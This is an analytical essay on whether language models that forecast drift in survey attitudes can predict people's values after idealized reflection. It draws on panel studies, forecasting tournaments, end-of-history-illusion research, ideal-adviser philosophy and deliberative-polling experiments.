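Sometimes a population's attitudes change too fast for generational replacement to be the cause. Ghenis found that acceptance of same-sex relations fell in every age group between 2021 and 2024, from 79% to 69% among people under 30 and from 53% to 45% among those 65 and over. Only a small part of the adult population is replaced in three years, and the newcomers were more accepting than the people who died. Either many people changed their answers, or the two surveys measured opinion differently.

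Researchers could reduce the problem by forecasting birth cohorts instead of age groups. For example, a model would predict the 2024 answers of people born between 1971 and 1980 using earlier answers from people born in those years. No new generation could enter the group, although deaths, migration and differences between samples could still shift its average. This would be a better test than forecasting all adults, but opposite changes within a cohort would still cancel out.

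### How well social scientists forecast

A model's forecasts would be easier to judge if people had attempted the same task. Nobody seems to have asked experts to forecast the GSS questions in Ghenis's test, but a large project has compared social scientists' forecasts of other American trends with simple statistical ones. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) reports the project's two tournaments, held during the COVID-19 pandemic. Teams received monthly data from January 2017 onwards and forecast up to 12 series, including support for each party, political polarization, life satisfaction, and racial and gender bias.

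In the first tournament, 86 teams made forecasts in May 2020 for the following 12 months. In the second, 120 teams made forecasts in November for the following six months. The organizers compared the teams' forecasts with those from three simple methods: the historical average, a straight line, and a random walk, which starts from the latest figure and adds changes like those seen in the past.

| Tournament | Teams | Series on which scientists beat all three simple methods |
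|---|---|---|
| First, 12 months | 86 | 1 of 12 |
| Second, 6 months | 120 | 5 of 12 |

In the first tournament, the scientists clearly succeeded only in forecasting explicit bias about gender and careers. The organizers also asked 802 members of the public to make the first set of forecasts. The scientists were more accurate than the public on four of the 12 series, but the overall difference was not significant.

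About half the teams relied on theory or intuition without modelling the data, and they were less accurate than the teams that modelled it. Among statistical models, simpler ones tended to be more accurate. Teams with a member who had published research on the subject were slightly more accurate, but a team's confidence was unrelated to its accuracy.

Even experts often fail to beat simple methods, which is partly why persistence is an important baseline for a language model. But these results aren't a standard for forecasts over decades. Over a few months, real trends are small compared with monthly fluctuations, so simple methods are hard to beat. Over 14 years, the GSS figures moved by an average of nine points, which gives a knowledgeable forecaster more room to improve on persistence.

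The period was also unusual because many series moved sharply in the first six months of the pandemic and then began to return to earlier levels. Teams often started from the latest figures and predicted too little change, whereas GPT-4o predicted that a rise would continue when it had reversed. Teams that entered both tournaments made smaller errors when they forecast the same months with six more months of data, so the new data helped, though the forecasts were still far from reliable.

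### How well people forecast their own values

The most relevant human benchmark for a test on individuals is the person's own forecast. People predicting their values ten years ahead may know about doubts or plans that no survey has recorded. The best-known research on such forecasts suggests that people expect too little change. In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) studied more than 19,000 people and concluded that people of every age believe they have changed a lot but will change relatively little from now on.

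In a study of values, 2,717 adults aged 18 to 68 rated the importance of ten things, such as success and security. Some then rated them as they thought they would have ten years earlier, and others as they expected to ten years later. The researchers compared the predictions of people of one age with the recollections of people ten years older, such as 30-year-olds with 40-year-olds. The younger people predicted less change than the older people remembered. The difference was smaller among those over 50, but still present.

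The study did not follow anyone for ten years, so the gap could arise because people exaggerate how much they have changed, not because they underestimate how much they will change, as Jarrett (2013) pointed out in *The "end of history illusion" illusion*. Quoidbach and colleagues tried to rule this out for personality with Midlife in the United States (MIDUS), a panel that had measured the personalities of 3,808 adults twice, about nine years apart. Their measure of agreement, which is 1 when two sets of ratings are identical, was 0.52 between the two MIDUS interviews, 0.51 between people's current and remembered personalities, and 0.65 between their current and predicted ones. They concluded that people's memories were roughly accurate but their predictions were not.

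The different questionnaire in MIDUS weakens this comparison, and so does measurement error. Two interviews nine years apart contain separate errors, which lower the agreement between them even for people who haven't changed. Someone who rates their present and future personality in one sitting is likely to make similar errors in both ratings. If the MIDUS measure had a retest reliability of 0.8, correcting for measurement error would raise its agreement from 0.52 to 0.65, the same as for predictions. On that assumption, people predicted about the right amount of change but remembered more than had occurred.

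Jarrett also described a problem with asking for a single prediction. Suppose a woman rates the importance of security as 4 out of 7. She thinks there is a 30% chance that she will choose 5 in ten years, a 30% chance of 3, and a 40% chance of 4 again. Her best single prediction is 4, so the study would record a predicted change of zero. But if she is right about the chances, people like her will move up or down by an average of 0.6 points, and the study would find more change than they predicted even though they did not underestimate it.

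The same difficulty affects the study of preferences, which asked about favourite music, food, holidays and hobbies, and the name of a best friend. Berreby explains the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg's objection that someone can expect to change in general without expecting any particular preference to change. If each of the five answers has a 30% chance of changing, "the same" is the best prediction for each, even though one or two will probably change.

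Quoidbach and colleagues partly addressed this by asking another 1,163 people how much they had changed or would change as a person, without asking in what way. People again predicted less change than others remembered. This result doesn't depend on knowing the direction of change, but it still relies on memory and isn't specifically about values.

Later research did compare people's predictions with their own later ratings, though only for life satisfaction. Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?*, used three waves of MIDUS. At the second wave, people predicted how satisfied they would be in ten years, and at the third, nine years later, they rated their actual satisfaction. Harris and Busseri found that most people had been accurate or had expected too much change. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, in *Your life satisfaction will change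 more than you think*, examined the same data and concluded that people systematically expect too little change.

Busseri and Harris (2020) replied in *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'* that the disagreement came from whether the analysis counts the direction of change. Suppose two people rate their satisfaction at 7 and both expect to reach 8. One later reaches 9 and the other falls to 5. Their average is still 7, so on average they expected too much improvement. But each moved two points after predicting one, so they also expected too little change in absolute terms.

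None of this shows how well people forecast their own moral and political opinions. Researchers could find out by asking panel members how likely they are to give each answer in ten years, then interviewing them again at that point. Asking for probabilities would let people express doubt without guessing which way their views will move. Researchers could also give a language model the same person's earlier answers and score both forecasts against persistence and the shrunk average. They could then check whether the model improves on the person's own forecast, since people learn nothing new about how their views will change from a model that only matches what they predicted themselves.

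## Whether forecasting ordinary change tells us about idealized reflection

Suppose a language model passes the strict test on the Dutch panel. It beats the shrunk average and the regression, and its advantage disappears when researchers shuffle its forecasts among people with the same early answers. The model can then forecast some ordinary drift. To conclude anything about what those people would value after idealized reflection, we need a further argument:

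1. If a model is skilled at forecasting how a person's attitudes drift, it represents how that person's attitudes respond to causes.
2. Idealized reflection would change the person's attitudes through the same dispositions.
3. So skill at forecasting drift is evidence of skill at predicting the outcome of idealized reflection.

The argument has some appeal. A woman might disapprove of same-sex relationships until her nephew comes out and she gets to know his partner. A model might have forecast her change of mind from earlier answers in which she put family loyalty above religious rules. In some ideal-adviser theories, the idealized person is vividly acquainted with the relevant facts, and getting to know one couple gives her a little of that acquaintance. If knowing one couple changes her mind, she might respond similarly to a fuller picture of many couples' lives.

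The theories also give a reason to expect some continuity between the actual person and the idealized one. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, notes that it is attractive to think a person's good depends on something in that person, because this helps explain why people care about their own good. A theory would lose this advantage if the idealized self had no psychological connection to the actual person.

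### What a successful forecast shows about a person

The objection to the first premise is that a model can forecast well without representing how any individual responds to causes. It might have learned a population trend, or its forecasts might benefit from regression to the mean. The scoring methods described earlier deal with most of this problem.

A forecast that still does well contains information about individuals, but perhaps only about who changes, not why. Suppose opponents of abortion who stop going to church are more likely than other opponents to accept it ten years later. Some may change their view because they no longer face the congregation's disapproval. Others may stop going because they already doubt the church's teaching on abortion. A model could use the pattern to forecast both groups equally well. But more reflection would probably make the doubters more accepting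 of abortion, while reflection alone might not have changed the views of those who were only responding to social pressure.

The best reply is that a model that forecasts well for the wrong reasons should eventually forecast badly. A model that did well in several countries, and both in decades when churches gained members and in decades when they lost them, would be less likely to depend on the circumstances of one period. Researchers could also score forecasts of how attitudes change after events that people didn't choose, such as a factory closure or a court ruling. Randomized information experiments, in which chance decides who receives certain facts, would be a more direct test. If a model passed many such tests, the first premise would have good support, but the searches described earlier found no study that had given a language model even the basic version.

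### What idealization would remove

Even perfect information about the causes of drift might mainly concern causes that idealization is meant to exclude. Some of the clearest lasting change in the GSS panels was on same-sex marriage, during years when leading Democrats came out in favour of it. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, describe party elites and voters as moving in "lock-step" on some divisive issues, with each influencing the other. A model could forecast which Democrats would come to support same-sex marriage by estimating how closely each of them follows the party. The tendency to follow the party is real and probably stable, but a fully informed person would have much less use for it, because people rely on their party partly to avoid studying every issue themselves.

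Ageing, circumstance and manipulation cause similar problems. Someone may become more cautious with age because they tire more easily. A man who loses his job may favour redistribution until he finds another. A campaign that spreads a false story about immigrants might shift thousands of answers, and a model that forecast the shift would score well for predicting that people would be deceived.

A defender of the argument can reply that the same event often has some effects that idealization would remove and others it would keep. Older people in the GSS updated more than younger ones on whether ageing parents should live with their children. Caring for a parent can leave someone exhausted and resentful, but it also teaches them what care involves, which an ideal adviser would have to know. Following a party can also be a rough way of responding to reasons, if its leaders share the voter's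 values and know more about the issue.

Ordinary drift probably contains some information about reflection, but a backtest doesn't distinguish between causes of change. In the earlier illustration, durable change had a variance of 0.05. Suppose that 0.04 of this comes from party cues and 0.01 from learning relevant facts, and that the two are unrelated. A model that predicts only the change from party cues would reduce squared error four times as much as one that predicts only the change from learning. It would therefore rank higher in the backtest, despite having less of the information that matters for reflection.

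Views that never change are a separate problem. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible and the marriage would fail. If a panel survey asked her every year whether she wanted to marry him, a forecast of no change would be right every time, although full information would overturn her wish. Most people's answers to most moral questions also show no lasting change over a few years. A correct forecast of no change gets the same score whether those people's views would survive any amount of scrutiny or they have never come across a good reason to doubt them.

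We may learn something from similar people who did acquire the missing facts, much as the woman might ask what happened to other couples like them. But this works only for facts that somebody in the panel has learned, and idealization may require more. According to *Against utilitarianism*, the writer Gwern's summary of this debate, Loeb thought it implausible to limit the relevant information to the science of the person's own day. An idealized person might therefore have information that nobody had during any wave of the survey.

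### Extrapolating beyond what a panel observes

Suppose that a man's answer to a seven-point question about prison sentences, where 7 means that they should be much longer, depends only on x, the share of the relevant information that he has. Model A predicts an answer of 4 + x for every value of x. Model B predicts the same when x is below 0.5, but an answer of 2 when x is above 0.5.

| Share of relevant information (x) | Model A | Model B |
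|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.1 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| 0.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| 0.6 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

If model B is right, the man might begin with reports of crimes, which make him slightly more severe, and change his mind sharply once he has learned enough about life in prison. But if nobody in the panel gets beyond x = 0.1, the two models make identical forecasts for everyone, so their scores will be the same however large the panel is. Their predictions of what the man would think with full information still differ by three points.

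Someone could reasonably prefer model A because it is simpler, and scientists often extrapolate successfully by choosing the simpler model. But that preference assumes that people's views change smoothly as they learn, which the panel can't test. An experiment called America in One Room gives some reason to doubt it. More than 500 American voters spent a long weekend in 2019 discussing policy, and Republicans' answers on the toughest immigration proposals shifted by as much as 40 percentage points. A control group that stayed at home hardly changed its views on policy. Extrapolating from the control group would have predicted almost none of the change among those who attended.

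### How much a pass should count

The argument claims only that success in a backtest is evidence, so we also need to ask how strong the evidence is. The following figures are invented. Suppose that 20% of candidate models track reflection, meaning that they would correctly predict what people would value after it. Suppose also that 90% of those models pass the backtest, and so do 60% of the others. With 1,000 candidates, the results would be:

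| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models that track reflection | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Other models | 480 | 320 | 800 |
| All models | 660 | 340 | 1,000 |

Of the 660 models that pass, 180 track reflection, so a pass raises the probability that a model tracks reflection from 20% to 27%. A failure lowers it to about 6%, since only 20 of the 340 models that fail track reflection. On these figures, a backtest is better at ruling models out than at showing that they can be trusted.

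Repeating the test eliminates models that pass by luck, but not models that are right about drift and wrong about reflection. If model A were right about reflection, model B would be wrong about it and would still pass whenever A did. Ten passes in a row therefore would not raise the probability to 94%, as they would if each pass counted as independent evidence.

The 90% figure is also doubtful. If researchers chose a sample size that gives an 80% chance of detecting a true improvement, a model with the right skill would still fail one test in five. A good model of reflection might also forecast drift badly. Suppose it correctly predicts that a certain voter would reject a tariff if she understood its effects. Her party's leaders then endorse the tariff, she never looks into it, and she says in the survey that she supports it. Researchers would count the model's prediction as an error even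 though it was right about reflection.

Suppose 60% of the models that don't track reflection pass the test. If 60% of the models that do track it also pass, the result is not evidence either way. If only 40% of them pass, a pass lowers the probability that a model tracks reflection from 20% to 14%, and a failure raises it to 27%.

A defender could reply that researchers should ask the model both what the voter would think with full information and what she will tell the survey. A model with enough information to answer the first question should also be able to work out how she will respond when she knows much less. That seems reasonable up to a point, but forecasting her actual answer also requires predicting events, such as which policies her party's leaders will adopt, and someone could understand her very well without being able to predict those.

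Researchers have more control over the other figure, the 60% pass rate among models that don't track reflection. Stricter scoring would fail many of those that rely on trends or regression to the mean. If it reduced the 60% to 20%, and 80% of the models that track reflection still passed, a pass would raise the probability that a model tracks reflection from 20% to 50%. How far the 60% can fall depends on how many of the mistaken models resemble model B, and panel data cannot show how many do.

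### Forecasting values under ideal conditions

Ghenis, who tested models on trends in the GSS, suggests forecasting what people would value under specified conditions, including material abundance, good information, time to deliberate and freedom from political manipulation, instead of what they will value in a given year. AI developers could then use these projected "post-reflection" values, as well as current preferences, to decide what their systems should aim for. He regards this as an advance on philosophical accounts of idealization because researchers can compare forecasts with later surveys.

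However, his tests did not compare forecasts of this kind with anything. The models forecast results for 2024, when Americans had neither abundance nor much time to deliberate. One model missed the fall in acceptance of same-sex relations. In his discussion, Ghenis treats the fall as probably short-term noise that matters little for the direction of values, though his conclusion leaves open whether it will last. But if missing a change is no evidence against a model's forecast of post-reflection values, then predicting one correctly is no evidence for it, because a success can make the forecast more probable only if a failure would have made it less probable.

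Ghenis also uses differences between richer and poorer people as a rough guide to life with fewer constraints. Acceptance of same-sex relations was 67% in the top income quarter of respondents and 43% in the bottom quarter. If AI made everyone richer, he suggests, opinion might move in the same direction. He acknowledges that education or living in a city might explain the gap. A panel would allow a better test, since researchers could check whether the same people became more accepting as their incomes rose. Even then, the test would measure the effects of having more money, which differ from those of thinking carefully.

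He thinks a prediction that people would endorse something after reflection has no normative authority and is only one consideration in a democratic decision, so even an accurate forecast would not settle what AI should do. He warns that using predicted preferences to override people's present choices would be paternalistic, and wants to ban it without a democratic mandate. This limits the proposal considerably, because a forecast adds little when it matches people's current preferences, and developers may not act on one that conflicts with them until the public has approved.

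An ideal-adviser theorist would give the forecast more weight on the question of what is good for someone. On this theory, a person's good is whatever her idealized self would want for her, so an accurate forecast of what that self would want is also an accurate account of her good. A government or company would still need further justification for acting on the forecast against her wishes.

### Whether there is a single answer to forecast

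Connie Rosati and David Sobel have both questioned whether an idealized self could have that authority. Rosati (1995) begins with the problem that it is hard to evaluate the lives open to us except from inside one of them. Suppose a young man could become either a priest or a touring musician. Whichever he chose, he might come to see the other life as shallow or wasted. The solution Rosati attacks, as Norlin (1995) explains in a review of her article, is to ask what the man would want if he fully understood both lives, imaginatively as well as intellectually.

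Rosati denies that the judgements of this fully informed self have authority over the actual person. One of her reasons, as Beaulieu summarizes it in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, is that the theory identifies people with their current motivations. The young man may also have ideals about what kind of person to be, and these may conflict with what currently motivates him. Beaulieu replies that such ideals are part of a person's motivations, so idealization can take them into account. If he is right, a forecaster needs to know about them too. SOEP includes questions about life goals in some waves, but a backtest on opinions about abortion and immigration would give the model little information about who the respondents want to become.

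Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, objects that one self may be unable to judge all the possible lives, and calls the whole approach "unworkable". In Gwern's reconstruction of the argument, an idealized self could learn what different lives are like in two ways. It could live them one after another and remember them all, but after years as a musician, it could not experience the priesthood as a man who had never known anything else would. Or it could forget each life before starting the next, but then it would judge the priesthood as a priest and music as a musician, and the judgements might conflict.

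The philosopher Mark Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's more general point that the limitations removed by idealization play "a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". If Sobel is right, the second premise is doubtful. The devotion that a model forecasts from the priest's survey answers may depend on his not knowing what it is like to live other lives, and idealization would remove that ignorance.

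Gwern replies that Sobel's argument works only if the idealized judge must never make a mistake. We compare lives imperfectly all the time, and a rough comparison may be good enough. Gwern also cites Anton Tupa, who argued that we can assess a life from facts about it without adopting the viewpoint of the person living it. Murphy suggests that a theory requiring less information might avoid the problem. In the prison example, that could mean asking what the man would think at x = 0.3 instead of x = 1. The forecast would need less extrapolation but carry less authority, because the man would still lack most of the relevant information, some of which might change his mind.

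Even if an idealized self can reach a verdict, different versions of that self may disagree. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) argues that the verdict may depend on the order in which someone learns things. He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who hears about this will probably see the novel as brainwashing, but if she reads it, she will think it has shown her a better way to live. It is unclear whether idealization should include reading it.

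We can usually choose between methods of inquiry by checking which one leads to the truth. In David Enoch's example, a watch needs a charged battery because it has to match the actual time, which doesn't depend on what the watch shows. On the theories at issue here, the idealized verdict makes something valuable, so there is no independent fact to check the choice of idealization against.

Suppose there are ten equally defensible ways for a woman to acquire all the relevant information. In seven of them, her final answer on a seven-point scale is 6, and in the other three it is 2. The average is 4.8, which is not close to either answer. A good forecast would have to give both answers and their probabilities. Panel data help little in estimating those probabilities, because each person goes through only one sequence of experiences. Other people's records show what happened after different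 experiences, but those people also differ from her in other ways.

Carlsmith thinks that different idealized versions of himself might still agree about a good deal. He suggests, for example, that hardly any of them would aim to eat as many bricks as possible. A model might therefore help identify views that nearly every idealized version of a person would reject, even if it can't determine which of the remaining views is right. But Carlsmith doesn't think people can simply defer to a hypothetical self, because they first have to choose which one to treat as an authority.

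### Changes that follow learning

Backtests could come closer to reflection by scoring only certain kinds of change. For example, a survey could include knowledge questions in every wave, and the backtest could score only forecasts about people whose knowledge has increased. A panel could ask about the law on abortion and the reasons women give for having one, as well as whether abortion should be legal.

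The selection problem is that people choose what to learn about. A woman who already doubts her opposition to abortion may read about it because of those doubts, so that the change in her views causes the learning. People who follow politics closely will also be overrepresented among the learners, and they may respond to new facts differently from everyone else. Researchers can compare the learners with people who had the same early answers, education and interest in politics but learned nothing, though this helps only with differences that the survey recorded.

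Some people counted as learners will not have learned anything. Someone who guesses between two options at both waves has a 25% chance of being wrong the first time and right the second, so if 400 people guess, about 100 will appear to have gained knowledge. Using more questions reduces this problem, but people who answer the same quiz repeatedly may look up the answers, which raises their scores without necessarily making them think harder about abortion.

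Learning facts may also be too small a part of reflection. Deliberative Polls, such as America in One Room, survey a random sample of people before and after bringing them together for discussion. Fishkin and colleagues report in their 2021 paper that when researchers tested the parts of this procedure separately, people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all. If ordinary learning has the same effect, selecting people who have learned more will isolate few changes that resemble the results of reflection.

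### Changes people later endorse

Another option is to score forecasts only on changes that people later approve of. Interviewers could show someone her answers from 2010 and 2020 and ask which view she thinks is better considered. This would give some weight to her own judgement, as ideal-adviser theories do, and exclude changes that she attributes to anger or bad information.

People tend to approve of whatever they currently believe. Suppose 100 people come to accept abortion, and five years later 60 still accept it while 40 have gone back to opposing it. If 90% of each group say their present view is better considered, a researcher who asks only those who still accept abortion will record 54 endorsed changes and miss 36 people who endorse reversing the same change. Dropout makes this selection worse if people who regret a change are harder to reach. Carlsmith makes a similar point about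 idealization when he argues that brainwashing could leave a person convinced that she had finally seen the truth.

Researchers could also ask people beforehand which influences they would welcome and which they would regard as manipulation. Scoring only changes that a person approves of both before and after would exclude the altruist who becomes an egoist by reading a novel. But it would also favour people who were already open to changing their minds. It would leave out some changes that the person could not have imagined approving beforehand, and those may be among the most important that reflection could produce.

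### Changes that last after deliberation

The third option is to score forecasts of changes that last after organized deliberation, which comes closer to the conditions in ideal-adviser theories. For America in One Room, the research organization NORC recruited 523 registered voters who completed a weekend of deliberation in Dallas, and a control group of 844. The Dallas participants received briefing papers with arguments for and against each proposal. They discussed the economy, immigration, health care, the environment and foreign policy in groups of about 13, and questioned experts with opposing views.

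Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, followed the participants and the control group for over a year. They combined answers on 26 highly polarized proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). Over the weekend, the participants moved left overall but right on the economy. Ten months later, they had moved much of the way back. The remaining difference from their original scores largely disappeared when the researchers compared them with the control group.

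A rule that scored only lasting changes would therefore exclude most of the changes the weekend produced. It's not obvious that it should, because the participants went home to their usual friends and news sources during a bitter election campaign, and they probably forgot some of what they had heard. If that is why their views reverted, their answers at the end of the weekend may be closer to their idealized views than their answers ten months later. Requiring a change to last excludes passing moods, but here it might exclude the effects of careful thought too.

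The researchers asked participants which party controlled each house of Congress. Participants did no better immediately after the weekend than before it, but significantly better ten months later. Over the same ten months, their policy views moved back towards where they had started. A backtest that scored only changes accompanied by rising general knowledge would have counted this reversion as a better-informed change of view.

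A year after the weekend, the two groups also differed in how they intended to vote. Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points among the participants and by 3.8 points in the control group, which implies that his share of the vote was roughly 12 points higher among participants. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this difference to a "civic awakening", in which participants followed the campaign more closely, learned more and had more confidence in their own opinions. In their analysis, the shift in policy views during the weekend increased the chance of voting for Biden by only about two points.

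Selection could explain some of the rest. Participants had to be willing to spend a long weekend discussing politics with strangers, and people who agree to that may be easier to persuade than those who would refuse. Fishkin and colleagues found little difference between the two groups at the start. The groups did not differ significantly on five of seven general knowledge questions, and they had almost identical opinions of people who strongly disagreed with them. The differences between the groups also stayed stable from wave to wave, so dropout probably doesn't explain the voting gap. But none of these checks measures how easily people change their minds.

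The follow-up also comes close to testing the whole argument from drift to reflection. Fishkin and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the control group, who had spent an ordinary year, using people's characteristics and opinions from before the weekend to predict whether they would intend to vote for Biden or Trump a year later. The model fitted the control group well, with a pseudo-R² of 0.86 (a measure of fit on which 1 is perfect), compared with 0.11 for demographic facts alone. They then applied it to the participants. It was accurate on average for most of them, but it underestimated support for Biden among people with policy scores between 3 and 5, especially those above 4. These were the moderates whose political engagement had increased most, so the model was wrong about many of the people the deliberation had most affected.

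This result comes from one statistical model predicting one vote, and selection might account for part of its error. A weekend of discussion is also far from full information. But in this case, a good forecast of what people would do without deliberation was a poor guide to what they did after it.

Researchers could run the same comparison with language models by giving several models both groups' initial answers and asking each to forecast the later answers of those who deliberated and those who didn't. If the models that did best on the control group also did best on the participants, that would support the argument from drift to reflection. A different ranking would count against it. With about 520 participants, researchers could reliably detect a skill of around 6% on a single question, which may be enough because deliberation moves people much further than ordinary drift does.

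Current models have probably trained on accounts of the 2019 event's results, so researchers would need to register forecasts before a new event. They could also reduce the selection problem by recruiting people willing to attend and choosing participants from among them at random. The test would still cover only the effects of a few days of discussion, so models A and B might make the same forecasts for everyone who attended.
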